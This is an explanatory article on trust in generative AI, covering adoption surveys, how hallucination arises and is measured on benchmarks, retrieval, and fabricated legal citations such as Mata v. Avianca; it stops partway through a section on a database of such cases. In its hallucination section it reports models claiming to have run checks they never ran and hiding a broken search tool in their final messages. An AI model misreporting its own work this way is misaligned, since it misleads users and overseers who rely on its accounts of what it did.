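# Trustworthiness and Responsible AI in the Adoption of Generative AI Across Industries

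## Generative AI assistants and how widely they are used

A generative AI assistant is software built on a large language model that writes, summarises, answers questions or carries out tasks on request. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Since late 2022 these assistants have spread through law firms, hospitals, banks, newsrooms and ordinary offices. Their output is often useful but sometimes wrong, and the errors can be hard to see. This has led to debate over *trustworthy AI* and *responsible AI*. Trustworthy AI is AI that deserves reliance because it has stated properties such as accuracy, fairness, security and accountability. Responsible AI refers to the practices and governance an organisation uses to try to give its systems those properties and to answer for those systems. The stakes depend partly on how many people use the tools, and published figures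 for usage range from about 20% to nearly 90%.

### What a language model does

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It splits the text it is given into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris", while an opening such as "The best argument against the merger is" leaves it spread over many tokens. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this several hundred times for a page of prose.

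The probabilities come from training. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and, after each batch, adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that its predictions move slightly closer to the actual text. Further training on sample conversations, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers teaches the model to follow instructions. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to look up facts, and a probable sentence can still be false. A plausible falsehood of this kind is usually called a *hallucination*.

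An assistant is a model plus the software around it. The software gives the model standing instructions and the conversation so far. Often it also fetches relevant documents for the model, a technique called retrieval. It may also let the model search the web, run code or send an email. An assistant that takes many such actions in sequence with little supervision is called an *agent*.

### How assistants reached the office

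OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a website, so employees had to paste text into it and copy the answer back into their work. GitHub Copilot was already suggesting code inside programmers' editors. During 2023, Microsoft and Google began adding assistants to their word processors, spreadsheets and email, at first as paid extras. In January 2025, Google included its Gemini assistant in its standard business subscriptions, which gave it to customers who had never chosen an AI product.

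Search engines now show generated text too, and more US adults read it there, without seeking it out, than use chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reported that about half of US adults use chatbots, while 60% read AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results.

### Why the adoption figures differ

Two of the most quoted figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). It reports that 88% of surveyed organisations use AI and that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. The US Census Bureau's figures are far lower. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, cites Census data for August 2026 that put use at 22% of all US businesses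 and 42% of those with 250 or more employees. The Stanford and Census figures are compatible because they measure different things.

The 88% is the share of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey who said that their organisation used AI in at least one business function, so an organisation counts even if only one marketing team uses one tool. The survey's lowest revenue class is "under $100 million", which would include almost every business in the Census sample. Stanford HAI advises treating these self-reported results as directional. The same chapter gives two figures for generative AI alone, 79% in its text and 70% in its highlights.

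The 53% figure comes from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 and covers any use, at home or at work, though it could be mistaken for a global figure. The same chapter reports a Microsoft estimate of 28.3% for the United States, which places the country 24th in the world. The survey figure is nearly twice Microsoft's estimate.

The Census figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Each firm counts equally, regardless of size. The result depends heavily on the question's wording. Until November 2025, the survey asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", a phrase meant to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Bureau then changed the phrase to "any business function", and measured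 adoption rose from about 10% to about 18%, as the economist Alex Tabarrok noted in *AI and Employment* (2026). The results may shift again, because since 19 October the form has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", following an executive order, as the programmer Simon Willison found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The last reading before that change, for late September and early October 2026, was 24.6% of all businesses, according to a chart of the Census data in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by the consultancy Kent Applied.

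Estimates of adoption also depend on whether they count firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year. Weighting the same survey answers by each firm's number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI the most. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census survey with two others from late 2025. In a household survey, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. In a survey of senior executives, firms employing 78% of the labour force had adopted some kind of AI, and firms employing 54% used language models.

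Allen attributes much of the spread to firm size and the make-up of the samples, but these cannot explain all of it. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' 78% for roughly the same months. The rest must come from who answers and how they interpret the question. Allen lists several possible reasons: Census respondents may think the question refers to substantial use, about one in ten of them answer that they do not know, and executives may feel some pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure.

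| Figure | Question | Unit counted | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (2025), Stanford HAI | Does your organisation use AI in at least one function? | Survey respondent | McKinsey's international business survey |
| 53% (2025), Stanford HAI | Do you use generative AI at all? | Person | US residents aged 18–64 |
| 41% (Nov 2025), Allen | Do you use generative AI for work? | Worker | US household survey |
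| 78% (Nov 2025), Allen | Has your firm adopted AI? | Firm, weighted by employees | US senior executives |
| 22%; 42% of firms with 250+ staff (Aug 2026), Saeri and colleagues | Did the business use AI in the last two weeks, in any function? | Firm | US businesses of all sizes |

Respondents can answer yes to any of these questions on the basis of very little use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the household survey that Allen reports, only 12% of workers used generative AI every day.

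The figure for workers, about four in ten, is probably the most useful for questions of trust, because individual people produce and pass on the text that others rely on. It is an average, and use varies widely by industry. Allen gives higher figures for two industries where a written error can be expensive: 63% for finance and 62% for professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting.

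### Four reasons adoption raised a question of trust

Offices adopted spreadsheets and email without a comparable debate about whether to trust them. Generative AI assistants differ from that earlier software in four relevant ways.

An assistant's output is open-ended, and there is no specification to test it against. An accountant can check a payroll program against the tax tables because each input has one right output. A contract, however, can be summarized well or badly in many ways, and no list of test cases covers everything that staff will type. Stanford HAI, in its chapter on responsible AI, defines reliability in terms of a particular scope and an acceptable level of performance, and gives the example of a team that sets target accuracy and failure thresholds before launch. That is workable for a tool that sorts invoices. For a general assistant, the team would first have to decide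 what the tool is for, and then rely on colleagues to use it only for those purposes.

Assistants also tend to arrive through software updates. A firm normally reviews the security and contract of a new system before buying it, and perhaps runs a trial. It may not do any of this when an update adds an assistant to a word processor it licensed years ago, so it can start using generative AI without anyone having decided that it should.

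Errors in AI-generated text are hard to spot because the writing is fluent. A hurried human draft usually contains some warning, such as a clumsy phrase or a missing figure, but a language model presents wrong figures in the same even prose as right ones. The reader can find the mistake only by checking the content against another source, which uses up part of the time the assistant saved.

Finally, some staff use assistants without permission, which is known as "shadow AI". Employers who are unaware of this use cannot review the AI-drafted work or control what confidential material staff enter. Evidence on how common it is is dated. Allen cites surveys from 2023 and 2024, by the Conference Board and by Microsoft and LinkedIn, that found a non-trivial amount of use without the knowledge or approval of management or the IT department. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the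 gap between surveys, because so many executives now report adoption, though it may remain a problem inside firms. Even when an employer provides an approved assistant, employees can still prefer a personal account on another one.

### People use assistants more than they trust them

The most independent evidence on trust comes from a U.S. Census Bureau household survey of June 2025, which had no AI company or consultancy behind it. The sample was about 30,000 households, according to the bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). In *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), the non-profit data publisher USAFacts reports that 35% of adults surveyed said someone in their household had used AI to find information in the past two months, and that 14% of people trusted that information.

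The comparison is rough because the figure for use covers households, while the figure for trust covers individuals. But even if every adult who trusts the information lived in a household that uses AI to find it, those adults would make up only 14 of every 35 adults in such households, or two in five.

A larger international survey found a narrower gap between use and trust. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, a firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the survey, 58% of employees used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly, and 53% trusted it for work. In most North American and European countries, about half used it and between 40% and 48% trusted it. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% used it and trust was similarly high, although online samples in emerging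 economies lean towards urban and educated people. Low trust is therefore the pattern in the richer Western countries rather than worldwide.

AP-NORC (2026), a US polling centre, found that adults' use of AI grew between 2024 and 2026 even though scepticism persisted. Daily chatbot use rose from 6% to 11% of adults, and daily use of AI search results rose from 7% to 15%. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University poll that found weekly use of language models among 65% of US adults in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2025.

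People can reasonably use a tool they do not trust, since a rough draft is useful if somebody checks it. But they may not always check. In the Elon poll, 51% of users said that they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time, and 39% said that they were growing too dependent on the answers. These responses describe habits and do not measure how many errors got through, but they suggest that users who doubt a tool are not always careful with it.

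### How growing use can outrun falling error rates

A simple relation connects adoption with harm:

**harmful errors = uses × error rate × share not caught**

"Uses" is the number of outputs that people would rely on in a given period. The error rate is the fraction of those outputs that contain a mistake serious enough to do harm, and the last term is the fraction of those mistakes that get past any checks.

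If a firm's staff use an assistant 10,000 times a month, 5% of the outputs contain a serious error, and reviewers miss one error in five, the firm lets through 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 100 harmful errors a month. If use then grows fivefold while a better model cuts the error rate to 2%, the total rises to 50,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 200. The number of harmful errors doubles even though the assistant has become much more reliable for each user.

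To stay at 100, the firm would need either an error rate of 1% (a fall of 80%) or reviewers who miss only one error in ten. In general, if use grows by a factor of *k*, the error rate multiplied by the share of errors missed has to fall to 1/*k* of its old value to keep the total level. The three terms may also affect one another. A reviewer who has seen forty good outputs in a row may read the next one less closely, and if the share missed rose from 20% to 40% in the example, the total would be 400. Staff may also give a better assistant harder work, which would raise the error rate again.

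The relation gives every harmful error the same weight, although a wrong dose in a discharge note can do more harm than a wrong date in a newsletter. Its inputs are also poorly known. The first term requires the number of outputs, but the adoption figures above are counts of firms and people, and a workforce can make many more requests even if the share of workers using the assistants stays constant.

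### Recorded incidents

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public record of cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, and the annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The counts differ largely because human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database against a threshold, while the OECD's software collects cases more broadly.

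Both counts have risen sharply, and at least some of the rise is probably real. But both depend on someone, usually a journalist, reporting a case. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and highly visible events. A wrong figure in an internal memo rarely makes the news, so the most common kind of workplace error is nearly absent. The cases that are recorded are often of a different kind. Of three cases from 2025 that Stanford HAI describes, one concerns a chatbot's own output, the antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok. In the other two, criminals used AI to impersonate an actor and to clone a retailer's website.

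Neither count accounts for how often people used AI. The total rose between 2024 and 2025, but recorded incidents per use fell if use grew by more than 55%. Growing press interest in AI would raise the count however fast use grew. Calculating an error rate would require the number of outputs people relied on and a check of a random sample of them, and an archive of news reports doesn't include that information.

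## Hallucination: what it is, why it happens and how it is measured

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or not supported by the source the model was given. Some standards call this *confabulation*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

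### False about the world, or unsupported by the document

The definition covers two faults. A *factual* hallucination is a false claim about the world. A *faithfulness* hallucination is a claim that the supplied document does not support, even if the claim is true. Suppose a company's draft report gives sales growth as 8%, but the real figure is 6%. An assistant that writes 8% in its summary is faithful to the draft but repeats a false claim. If it writes 6%, perhaps because the figure was in its training text, the claim is true but still a faithfulness hallucination, because the draft does not support it. Developers test for the two separately. According to the digest *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published account of the model's tests and risks, has one set of tests for factual hallucinations and another for "input" hallucinations.

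Hallucination differs from lying because a liar states something they believe is false, whereas a model that invents a birthday usually has no correct date to hide. The distinction is less clear when an assistant reports on its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether models misreport their work on coding tasks, for example by claiming in the final message to have run a check that they never ran. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Ignorance is a poor explanation for these false reports because the model has access to the record of what it did, and OpenAI classifies the test under deception.

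An error from outdated knowledge is a statement that was true when the developer collected the training text but no longer is. Faulty reasoning draws a wrong conclusion from correct facts, as when an assistant quotes four quarterly figures correctly but adds them up wrong. Researchers do not always separate faulty reasoning from hallucination. Kalai and colleagues count it as a hallucination when DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answers 2 or 3. The model processes text in tokens such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spells out the word and correctly counts one D.

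Someone who finds a wrong sentence often cannot tell which fault produced it, and most tests record only that it is wrong. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because a newer source corrects outdated knowledge but not bad arithmetic.

### Why a base model writes falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of hallucination for each stage of training. The first stage, *pretraining* on a huge body of text, produces a *base model*, and the second, *post-training*, turns it into an assistant.

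The paper proves that a model trained only on true sentences can still write false ones. It does so by comparing writing with the easier task of judging, yes or no, whether a given statement is valid.

Among all the plausible statements of one kind, such as every sentence that gives a named person a birthday, a few are valid and the rest are errors. A test can draw half its items from the valid statements in the training text and half at random from the errors. Any language model can be given this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The model's answer counts as "valid" if that probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise.

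Each kind of mistake on this test has a cost when the model writes. If the model labels an error as valid, it has given that error a high probability, so it will sometimes write it. If it labels a valid statement as an error, it has given the statement too little probability. The missing probability has to be somewhere among the other low-probability statements, and nearly all of those are errors. Putting the two together gives the paper's central result:

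**error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the yes/no test − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ**

The 2 appears because errors make up half of the test. The next term is small when a question has many wrong answers. A birthday question has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the term is about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being *calibrated*, meaning its probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down. A calibrated model that mislabels 10% of the items on the birthday test will therefore write a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time.

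A model's accuracy on the yes/no test depends on the kind of fact. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help a model predict another. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum hallucination rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

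The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear in the log only once, then roughly one in five of the next sightings will probably be of a species not in the log. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, then the model has never seen about a fifth of the birthdays that people ask about. For those birthdays, a calibrated base model spreads its probability over the calendar, picks a date and is almost always wrong. The facts that appear once are used to estimate how many other facts are missing, and the model may still get them right because it may have memorised them all.

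The full theorem subtracts a few correction terms, one of which, (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N*, depends on the number of training examples, *N*. With a million examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, which reduces a 20% floor by more than half. With a hundred million, it is about 1.5 points, which leaves the floor at about 18%.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions resemble it. Neither assumption is true, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. They also list causes other than rare facts, including false statements that the model copies from its training text and questions unlike anything in it. The more important limit for workplaces is that the proof's minimum error rate applies to base models, which hardly any offices use.

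### Why guessing survives further training

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about the birthdays it never saw. Developers try this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model, like a student taking such an exam, should never leave a question blank. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gives partial credit at best.

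Their remedy is to charge for mistakes. The question's instructions would state a confidence threshold *t*, and the scoring would be:

- correct answer: +1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −*t* / (1 − *t*)

The expected score for an answer that is right with probability *p* is then *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) points. This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points (the paper mistakenly gives 2). If a model is 30% sure of its answer, the expected score for guessing is 0.3 points under ordinary grading but 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 under the 0.75 rule, so it does better to say that it does not know.

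| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues want this rule added to mainstream benchmarks. They think a separate hallucination test will be outweighed by the dozens of others that score a model lower for abstaining when unsure than for guessing.

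This part of the argument shows that guessing raises scores on most tests. It does not measure how much of the guessing in actual assistants comes from that incentive, and other factors may also contribute, such as users' preference for confident replies. In 2025, two versions of GPT-5 answered 44% to 46% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and hallucinated on 49% to 52%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. They did neither on about one question in twenty. Attempting nearly every question while knowing fewer than half of the answers is consistent with the effect one would expect from grading that rewards guessing.

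### Can hallucination ever be removed completely?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call hallucination "mathematically inevitable" and give several proofs. The main one uses diagonalisation, a technique from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. They number all the models on a list 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. They then define the "correct" answers so that the answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, regardless of its size or how long it was trained.

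A second theorem extends this to infinitely many wrong answers per model. The printed proof has an indexing mistake and establishes only one wrong answer per model, but a construction that returns to each model infinitely often fixes it. A third theorem concerns the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. So a model that answers yes or no to every such question must be wrong on infinitely many of them.

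I would not read much about office assistants into the first two theorems.

The theorems' "correct" answers are chosen only to make the models on the list wrong, and are not based on facts such as birthdays, tax rules or case law. The theorems also don't give an error rate, and a model that erred once in a trillion questions would satisfy the first of them.

All three proofs also leave out abstention. They count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, and the halting theorem allows only yes or no. If "I don't know" is available and does not count as an error, the conclusion no longer follows. For example, a program for the halting problem can easily avoid false answers by running the program in question for a million steps, then answering "it stops" if it has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise, though this leaves infinitely many questions open. The theorem establishes that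 every model must either err or abstain on some questions. Mohsin and colleagues partly concede this when they write that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness".

Kalai and colleagues conclude the opposite, that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They reason that a system which answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, but by their own theorem it cannot be calibrated in the way a base model is.

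The two papers are compatible, and how well an assistant can estimate whether its answers are correct determines whether it is useful or merely harmless. A chart of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, gives some reason for optimism. The base model's probabilities matched its actual success rate well, and the match became worse only after reinforcement learning, so the model had this information before later training degraded it, at least for that format. However, other theoretical work that they cite finds that a model that generalises beyond its training text cannot avoid all invalid output without losing part of the range of valid output.

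### Measuring faithfulness to a document

Hallucination is easiest to measure in summaries, because all the evidence is in the source document. The best-known tool is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software. HHEM is a small language model that reads a document and a summary and scores how well the document supports the summary, from 0 to 1. For its public leaderboard, Vectara gives every assistant the same documents and asks for a summary of each based on that document alone. An assistant's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

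This rate measures only faithfulness, because the test detects only unsupported additions. The summary that repeats the draft report's wrong 8% passes, as does one that copies three safe sentences and omits the clause the reader needed.

The judge also makes mistakes, and they matter more as the assistants improve. Suppose, hypothetically, that the judge flags 2% of accurate summaries and misses 20% of those containing hallucinations. An assistant that hallucinates in 3% of its summaries would then score 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 4.3%, and one that hallucinates in 1% would score about 2.8%. The first hallucinates three times as often, but its score is only about one and a half times as high. Small differences near the top of the leaderboard therefore deserve little weight.

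### AA-Omniscience and its misleading percentage

For factual hallucination, the most quoted figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. It tests what a model has stored from training. The company reports three numbers:

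- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The *index* adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining, on a scale from −100 to 100.
- The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

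The index is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with *t* set to 0.5. It rewards any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong, which is a lenient standard for answers such as drug doses.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and drops questions that had become too easy. In scores from about the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46. The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model was wrong on 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions. It declined or partly answered the remaining 10%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 22 / (22 + 10), or about 69%.

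The most accurate model on the benchmark had a hallucination rate of 69%, although it gave a wrong answer to fewer than one question in four. The rate covers only the 32% of questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it guessed on those questions instead of declining to answer. Readers will probably mistake it for the share of all answers that are false.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. By the same arithmetic, those figures imply that it got about 59% right and about 5% wrong.

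| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% | 7% |

(The index and Claude's accuracy are Artificial Analysis' figures, as is Gemini's hallucination rate. The rest follow from them, with rounding.)

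Claude answers more questions correctly, but Gemini is far less likely to mislead someone who doesn't check its answers. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It ranked outside the top three on the index, so its accuracy was at most about 49%, and it must have declined or only partly answered around half of the questions. Its low rate shows that a developer can train a leading model to stop guessing.

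*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a lower figure for Carbon than the benchmark's own 11%. The 4.2% may come from a later update, or the two figures may use different denominators, since 4.2% is close to Carbon's share of wrong answers over all questions.

If the hallucination rate is calculated as wrong answers divided by wrong and declined answers combined, a model that makes fewer errors can have a higher rate. For example, one model might get 40% of questions right, get 30% wrong and decline 30%, while another gets 90% right, gets 8% wrong and declines 2%. The second makes about a quarter as many errors, but its hallucination rate is 80%, compared with 50% for the first.

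None of these percentages is the chance that an everyday answer is false. That chance depends on how often people ask something that the model cannot get right:

**share of answers that are false = share of questions not answered correctly × hallucination rate**

On the benchmark, this is 0.32 × 0.69 = 22% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis picks hard questions on purpose. If 5% of the questions in an office were beyond the model, and it guessed at the same rate, the result would be about 3.4%. Many office requests, such as making an email shorter, barely draw on stored facts, and for others the assistant can search.

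The benchmark is fairly reliable for comparing models. Artificial Analysis publishes a tenth of the original questions, which developers could in principle train on. Across 86 models, however, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991.

Models have improved considerably over the year. When the index launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and only barely. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% in September 2026, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. These results come from the earlier set of questions and should not be ranked with the Gemini 4 scores. But they show that in the summer of 2026 it was still normal for a leading model to guess on nearly every question it could not answer.

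### OpenAI's tests on real conversations

OpenAI measures factual errors on prompts closer to what people type. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August update to ChatGPT, uses three sets:

- conversations from ChatGPT that are heavy with facts
- conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model
- difficult medical, legal and financial prompts

A second language model with web access checks the replies. It records the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one wrong claim. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, cut errors by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial prompts and by about 30% on the others.

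Hallucination can be measured per claim or per reply, and a low error rate per claim can still leave a long reply with a substantial chance of containing an error. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a reply with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. Reducing the rate per claim by 60%, to 0.8%, still leaves a 15% chance.

OpenAI chose these prompts because they are hard, and it warns that the results do not reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use. The 60% is a relative reduction, so it could describe a drop from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%. If the same reduction held in ordinary use, it would offset use growing to two and a half times its previous level, based on the relation between use and harmful errors set out earlier.

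The user-flagged set is also biased in favour of newer models. It consists of conversations in which an older model failed, so a new model that was no better overall would still look better there, because it would fail on different questions. This bias cannot explain the whole improvement, since Sol's errors fell by about as much on the other two sets.

The bias matters more for GPT-6 because the card for GPT-6 Astra reports factuality only on user-flagged conversations. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the specific error the user had flagged. The gains were largest at the cheapest and fastest settings, where the model spends the least time reasoning.

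A more precise figure has circulated for Astra, but it probably measures false claims about the model's own abilities rather than factual errors in general. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which the rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra. The announcement's text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely to misstate what it can do. That ratio matches the two percentages, so both passages seem to describe the same test, which would cover claims such as "I can open that file". The Next Web (2026) reported the numbers simply as Astra's hallucination rate.

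*Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that factual errors fell from 53.6% to 16.7% on OpenAI's internal tests for GPT-6.1 Terra, a later model in the family. The only hallucination test listed in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, is again the set of user-flagged conversations. If the figures come from that test, 16.7% is the error rate on conversations where an earlier model had already failed, and Terra's error rate on ordinary questions should be well below that.

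### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Most workplace assistants use retrieval to supplement what the model learned in training. A typical system cuts the firm's documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the system converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages (often with a keyword search as well) and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from them, usually with links. Web search works similarly, except that the passages come from a search engine instead of the firm's files.

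Retrieval can supply facts that a base model never saw. For example, a model can give an employee's birthday that appears nowhere in its training text if it is given the staff directory. Retrieval also corrects outdated knowledge, provided that someone keeps the files current, and it gives readers a source to check. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucination.

Several kinds of error remain even with retrieval. The search may return a passage that resembles the right one, such as last year's policy or the rule for another country, and the model will answer fluently from it. The source may be wrong. The model may also misread a good passage or add a detail that is not there, which is the kind of error HHEM is designed to detect. Mohsin and colleagues add that the model's input can hold only a limited amount of text, and that the answer can be loosely connected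 to the retrieved passages. Retrieval is also little help with arithmetic or counting letters.

Kalai and colleagues note that a model that has learned to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing useful. Suppose that the software finds the right passage for 90% of questions, that the model misreports it 3% of the time, and that the model gives a wrong answer to half of the questions for which the passage is missing. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 7.7%, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the failed searches. If the model abstained in nine in ten of the cases where it would have guessed wrong, the total would drop to 3.2%, whereas reading every passage correctly would only lower it to 5%.

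OpenAI tests an extreme version of this failure, in which the model needs to search but the search tool does not work. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Users can struggle to detect this behaviour because an answer from memory can look just like one from a source.

Overall figures for assistants with retrieval are scarce. Blake reports that First Page Sage, a marketing agency, reduced the hallucination rate to 8.6% by combining web retrieval with longer reasoning, and that a single instruction to flag uncertainty cut hallucinations by 26.9%. Like the other rates, these depend on the choice of questions, so the second result is more useful because the instruction is easy to try.

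A link can lead to a real document that does not support the sentence beside it. This error is harder to catch than an invented reference, which a reader can detect by looking it up, because the reader has to open the document and find the relevant passage. Tests of retrieval-based legal research tools have found such errors.

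## Fabricated references in law and consulting

Law and consulting have the best public record of what happens when nobody checks an AI assistant's output, because other people have reason to look up the references in their documents. In most cases, a model that lacks the right source invents a plausible one, since training rewards guessing over giving no answer, and a professional then signs the document.

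### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury. In early 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies. They asked ChatGPT for the text and filed what it produced. On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. The lawyers' conduct after the first error counted heavily against them. Castel based his finding of bad faith on "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court", as quoted in a guide for law firms by the legal data company Vaquill AI.

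One of the fakes, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, spread further after Castel attached a copy to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal research services, added its text to their databases, including working links to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Both removed the text within days. Only one other court has cited *Varghese* since, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer over fake citations.

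### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His AI Hallucination Cases database had 116 entries from 12 countries on 25 May 2025, when Willison (2025) drew attention to it in *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 1,522 around the end of May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November.

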